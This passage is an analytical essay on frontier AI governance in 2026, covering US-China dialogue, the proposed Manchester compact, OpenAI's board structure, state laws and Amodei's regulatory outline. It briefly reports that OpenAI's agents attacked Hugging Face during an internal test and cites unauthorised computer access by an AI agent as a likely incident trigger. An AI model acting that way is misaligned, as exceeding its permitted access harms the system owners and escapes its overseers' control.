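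A training run on the scale of GPT-4 would need only about 5,800 such chips and 8 megawatts, which a country could hide among ordinary data centres. Better software makes hiding easier because it reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If that requirement halved every year, after five years 9,000 chips could do what had taken 290,000.

A lasting agreement might therefore have to limit research as well as training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with research limits. Deciding what to prohibit would be difficult, and the paper leaves that question open. Researchers can also test ideas on small models or work them out on a whiteboard, and monitoring that work would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

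Inspectors would find it harder still to check what kind of system a country had built. A power meter gives the same reading whether a model reasons in English or in numbers, and developers can turn a finished model into an agent without another large training run. Inspectors would need access to the model and its records, which states would hesitate to give because it might expose military secrets. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that even with access, researchers must still solve several technical problems before one country can prove to another that its AI systems have certain properties. So states can currently verify a limit on the size of training runs much better than a promise to build a safer kind of AGI.

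### What the United States and China have agreed

After meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The announcement did not give a date for opening the channel or define which incidents would count, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

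Those details matter because the two governments have to know about an incident before they can report it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. He thinks a report would likely be triggered by an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

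On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help each side judge the other's safeguards, but it does not oblige either to delay a model.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. In 2024, Xi had agreed with Joe Biden that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are useful limits on military uses of AI, but they do not affect how companies build it.

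Trump has refused to slow development, saying the day after the September announcement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." In a post that month, quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials present AI safety as a shared problem. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in May 2026 that China and the United States should work together to develop and govern AI. But China also wants room to catch up. At the 2023 summit where China, the United States and more than twenty other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, insisted that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. The South China Morning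 Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* reported his speech. A pause in AI development at today's level would preserve the American lead, so if the Chinese government takes this principle seriously, it would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

Observers also disagree about how much China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." DeepSeek openly aims for AGI, but it is one company, not a national crash programme. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American leaders could be repeating the missile mistake of 1957 by taking risks to beat a rival that is trying less hard than they think. A credible exchange of information about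 each side's largest projects would help settle the question.

### Britain's proposal to the G20

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the compact's four aims: people should keep control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

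Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

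G20 members, including the United States and China, usually discuss AI in cooperative terms. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which mentioned competition or a race in connection with AI governance. But the two countries competed hard throughout those years, so the documents are better evidence of the language diplomats will accept than of how governments will act.

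The leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27 or 28 November 2027. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027, so it will decide on that model's design before the signing. The AI Security Institute expects to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. If those standards include a test of monitorability, companies could use it to choose designs well before any government signs the compact.

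## Who has the authority to choose

Anthropic will decide in January 2027 whether it is ready to train its next model, and no American or European official has to approve the decision. Boards, employees and governments can put pressure on such decisions, but their formal powers are much weaker before training starts than when a finished model is about to go on sale.

### What a board can do

A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI had designed its 2019 structure so that directors could put the mission before investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

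The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is weak evidence of what would happen if a board rejected an unsafe model. The directors never publicly tied his removal to a particular model, and many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. It does show that a board needs more than legal authority, because the directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

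The episode also prompted the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company's stock. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

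These powers are strong on paper, but most of the people who hold them also sit on the board they are supposed to check. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom are also on the company's. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline for adding a second such director. If the foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, those nine would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

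*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. A real test of that control would be a case where the committee stopped a model that managers wanted to release. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would count only if managers had wanted to release it, and the company's stated reasons don't suggest they did.

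### What employees can do

Employees have no formal vote on whether to train or release a model, but they can object, resign or inform the public. In July 2026, AI company employees made their case in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Two months later, Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, and Altman agreed with its main point. The letter may have contributed to this, but it was not binding, and the attack on Hugging Face that July gave the companies a separate reason to slow down.

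That September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes a critic from the company.

Employees may have more influence when they choose where to work. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in.

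All these forms of pressure depend on skilled people being hard to replace. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would be less vulnerable to a walkout. Its staff might also not want to walk out. Lotz mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees agree humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the report.

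### What governments can stop

Most of the rules in force by December 2026 concern release, and few let anyone stop anything.

| Rule | Stage it reaches | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Mainly release in Europe, with some notice during training | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market |
| California's SB 53 | Release, plus reports on the risks of internal use | None, only fines |
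| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly release | None, only fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests, and incident reports | None in Amodei's description |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | The weeks before release | None formally, though officials have limited a release in practice |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company's own controls | None |

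The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent rate of revenue. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training calculations, so officials may hear about a run before it ends. But they can't forbid the run, and their power to withdraw a product doesn't cover a model that a company in California uses only for its own research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an order to withdraw a product from sale would not have prevented that.

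California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it has already led to a dispute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it promised, including for loss of control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes between July and September.

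A developer can also avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law that is separate from its own safety policy. In an exchange covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal use.

New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the California, New York and Illinois laws, all of which Anthropic supported, as transparency legislation. They were meant to collect evidence for stricter rules later.

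The federal government has the weakest formal powers in the table but may have had the largest effect on a release. Under the June order, it asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to a powerful model. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, officials approved customers one by one and the launch was limited to about 20 partners, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026). Altman had publicly praised the order and was surprised by how strictly officials applied it. So a government can restrain a company without a statute, but such informal power gives companies no clear standard to meet and lets a president favour friendly ones.

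Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei welcomed it, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he warned one company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public.

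Halden, the imaginary company with a readable design and a cheaper unreadable one, could therefore choose the unreadable one without asking the US, California or EU authorities. It could then train the model, turn it into an agent and set it to work on its successor. The European Commission might later keep the product out of Europe, but by then Halden would have made all three technical choices that matter most for steering.

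A president could try to use emergency powers. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, that made developers report large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court has decided whether the law would allow a president to stop a run.

### What Amodei wants from Congress

Amodei's proposals would move public authority to an earlier stage. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they pass technical tests, and suggested that the government be able to block or reverse a release. In November he extended this to training and internal use. His outline for a federal law, which would apply only to frontier companies, has five elements:

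- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing with power to halt.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Officials could stop training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
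- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period** before a much more capable model could help build its successor.
- **Capability thresholds.** An agency would set them, and could block the training or use of a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety.

Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials would have to follow a clearly defined procedure before halting anything.

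The assessment before training would come while a company can still easily change the design, and it could cover whether people will be able to follow the model's reasoning. But its effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose experts agree only that a planned model's risk of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%, and the legal limit is 1%. The company could train the model if the regulator had to prove that the risk was too high, but not if the company had to prove that it was low enough. Amodei's outline does not settle who has to prove this, and with current tests the risk estimates for most frontier models could span the limit in the same way.

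In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case review fails because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They think it could give companies a stamp of approval to continue dangerous development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid this problem with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development. But someone would still have to define superintelligence and measure whether a model met the definition.

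Embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that companies have already tried. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI followed. thezvi says neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

Amodei draws on banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Banking also shows the limits of access. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had identified many of its problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model must likewise be able to report it to someone who can halt it, so the second element of Amodei's plan matters more than the third.

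*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large AI developers as businesses, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models. It points out that an AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on a model's training computation may go out of date quickly. Regulating companies would also suit the decisions that are hardest to steer, because a company decides how to use AI in its research whether or not it has a new model to submit.

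### Whether the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. A $20 million safety audit would take 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion a year, but only 0.03% for one that earns $68 billion, roughly Anthropic's current rate. The larger company might welcome the audit because it hurts smaller rivals more.

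Supporters of regulation reply that the rules would exempt small companies. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have imposed its main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This would protect a start-up that builds on someone else's model. It would do less for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, because that company would have to exceed the threshold to succeed. But such a company would also be building systems as dangerous as Anthropic's, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rules.

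The economist Alex Tabarrok offers another reply, reported by UA.News. He says real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

Tabarrok's reply is less reassuring after the October 2026 leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. This contradicts the company's June framework, in which Anthropic (2026) wanted any override of state law to be narrow. One of its top lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing decisions that were costly to the company, including its support for California's law and its delay of the Mythos model.

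The leaked bill suggests a different danger from the one Sacks describes. Anthropic might gain more from a weak law that removes stricter ones than from a strong law that burdens its rivals. To test this, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Companies and the Trump administration have spent more than a year trying to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered too burdensome.

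Supporters of a single standard argue that fifty sets of rules would be slow and expensive to follow. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Most of the bills don't concern how companies build frontier models, so the figures provide little evidence about the cost of safety rules for a few developers.

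Opponents answer that the states have acted while Congress has not. If a federal law replaces state powers with weak federal ones, the public could end up less protected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this imbalance in OpenAI's proposal, which specified the override of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors a federal system would need.

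Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan moved closer to Amodei's position on 19 November by proposing that more protective state laws should survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

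A federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states exceed them could still lead to lawsuits. If it required incident reports within 15 days, a state law requiring them within three would clearly be stricter. A state law that allowed 30 days but let the state suspend a release would be harder to classify, and a court might have to decide.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate under its usual rules, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each house, which could mean persuading 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. States can move sooner, and Democrats also gained six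 governorships.

### Experts and public consent

The case for leaving these choices to experts is that the choices change too fast and are too technical for legislators. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical capability in cybersecurity in about seven months, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and argues that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Citizens already let specialists approve medicines rather than voting on each one themselves.

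A medicines agency works under a law passed by elected legislators, and it judges drugs that patients mostly choose to take. But nobody outside an AI company chooses to bear the risk of its next training run. The acceptable level of risk isn't a technical question, either. Two researchers might agree that a project has a 1% chance of catastrophe and would bring a cancer cure five years sooner, yet disagree about whether to go ahead. Their expertise doesn't entitle either of them to decide for everyone else.

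Polls show that many Americans care about AI, but are weaker evidence of which path they would choose. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, though some may have been thinking about electricity bills. In June the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, polled the districts of the two representatives behind the federal draft. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risks, and 63% in Trahan's opposed weakening their local protections. In a 2025 Gallup survey that addressed the trade-off more directly, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

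These answers support regulation in general, but they don't show whether people would pay more for a readable design, or wait longer for new medicines if that kept AI from building its successors. Legislators could decide questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and which decisions need permission, and an agency could measure whether a particular system meets the standard. That would give Americans a say through their representatives. People in other countries would face many of the same risks without a say, unless their own governments could refuse a system or negotiate over how American companies build it.
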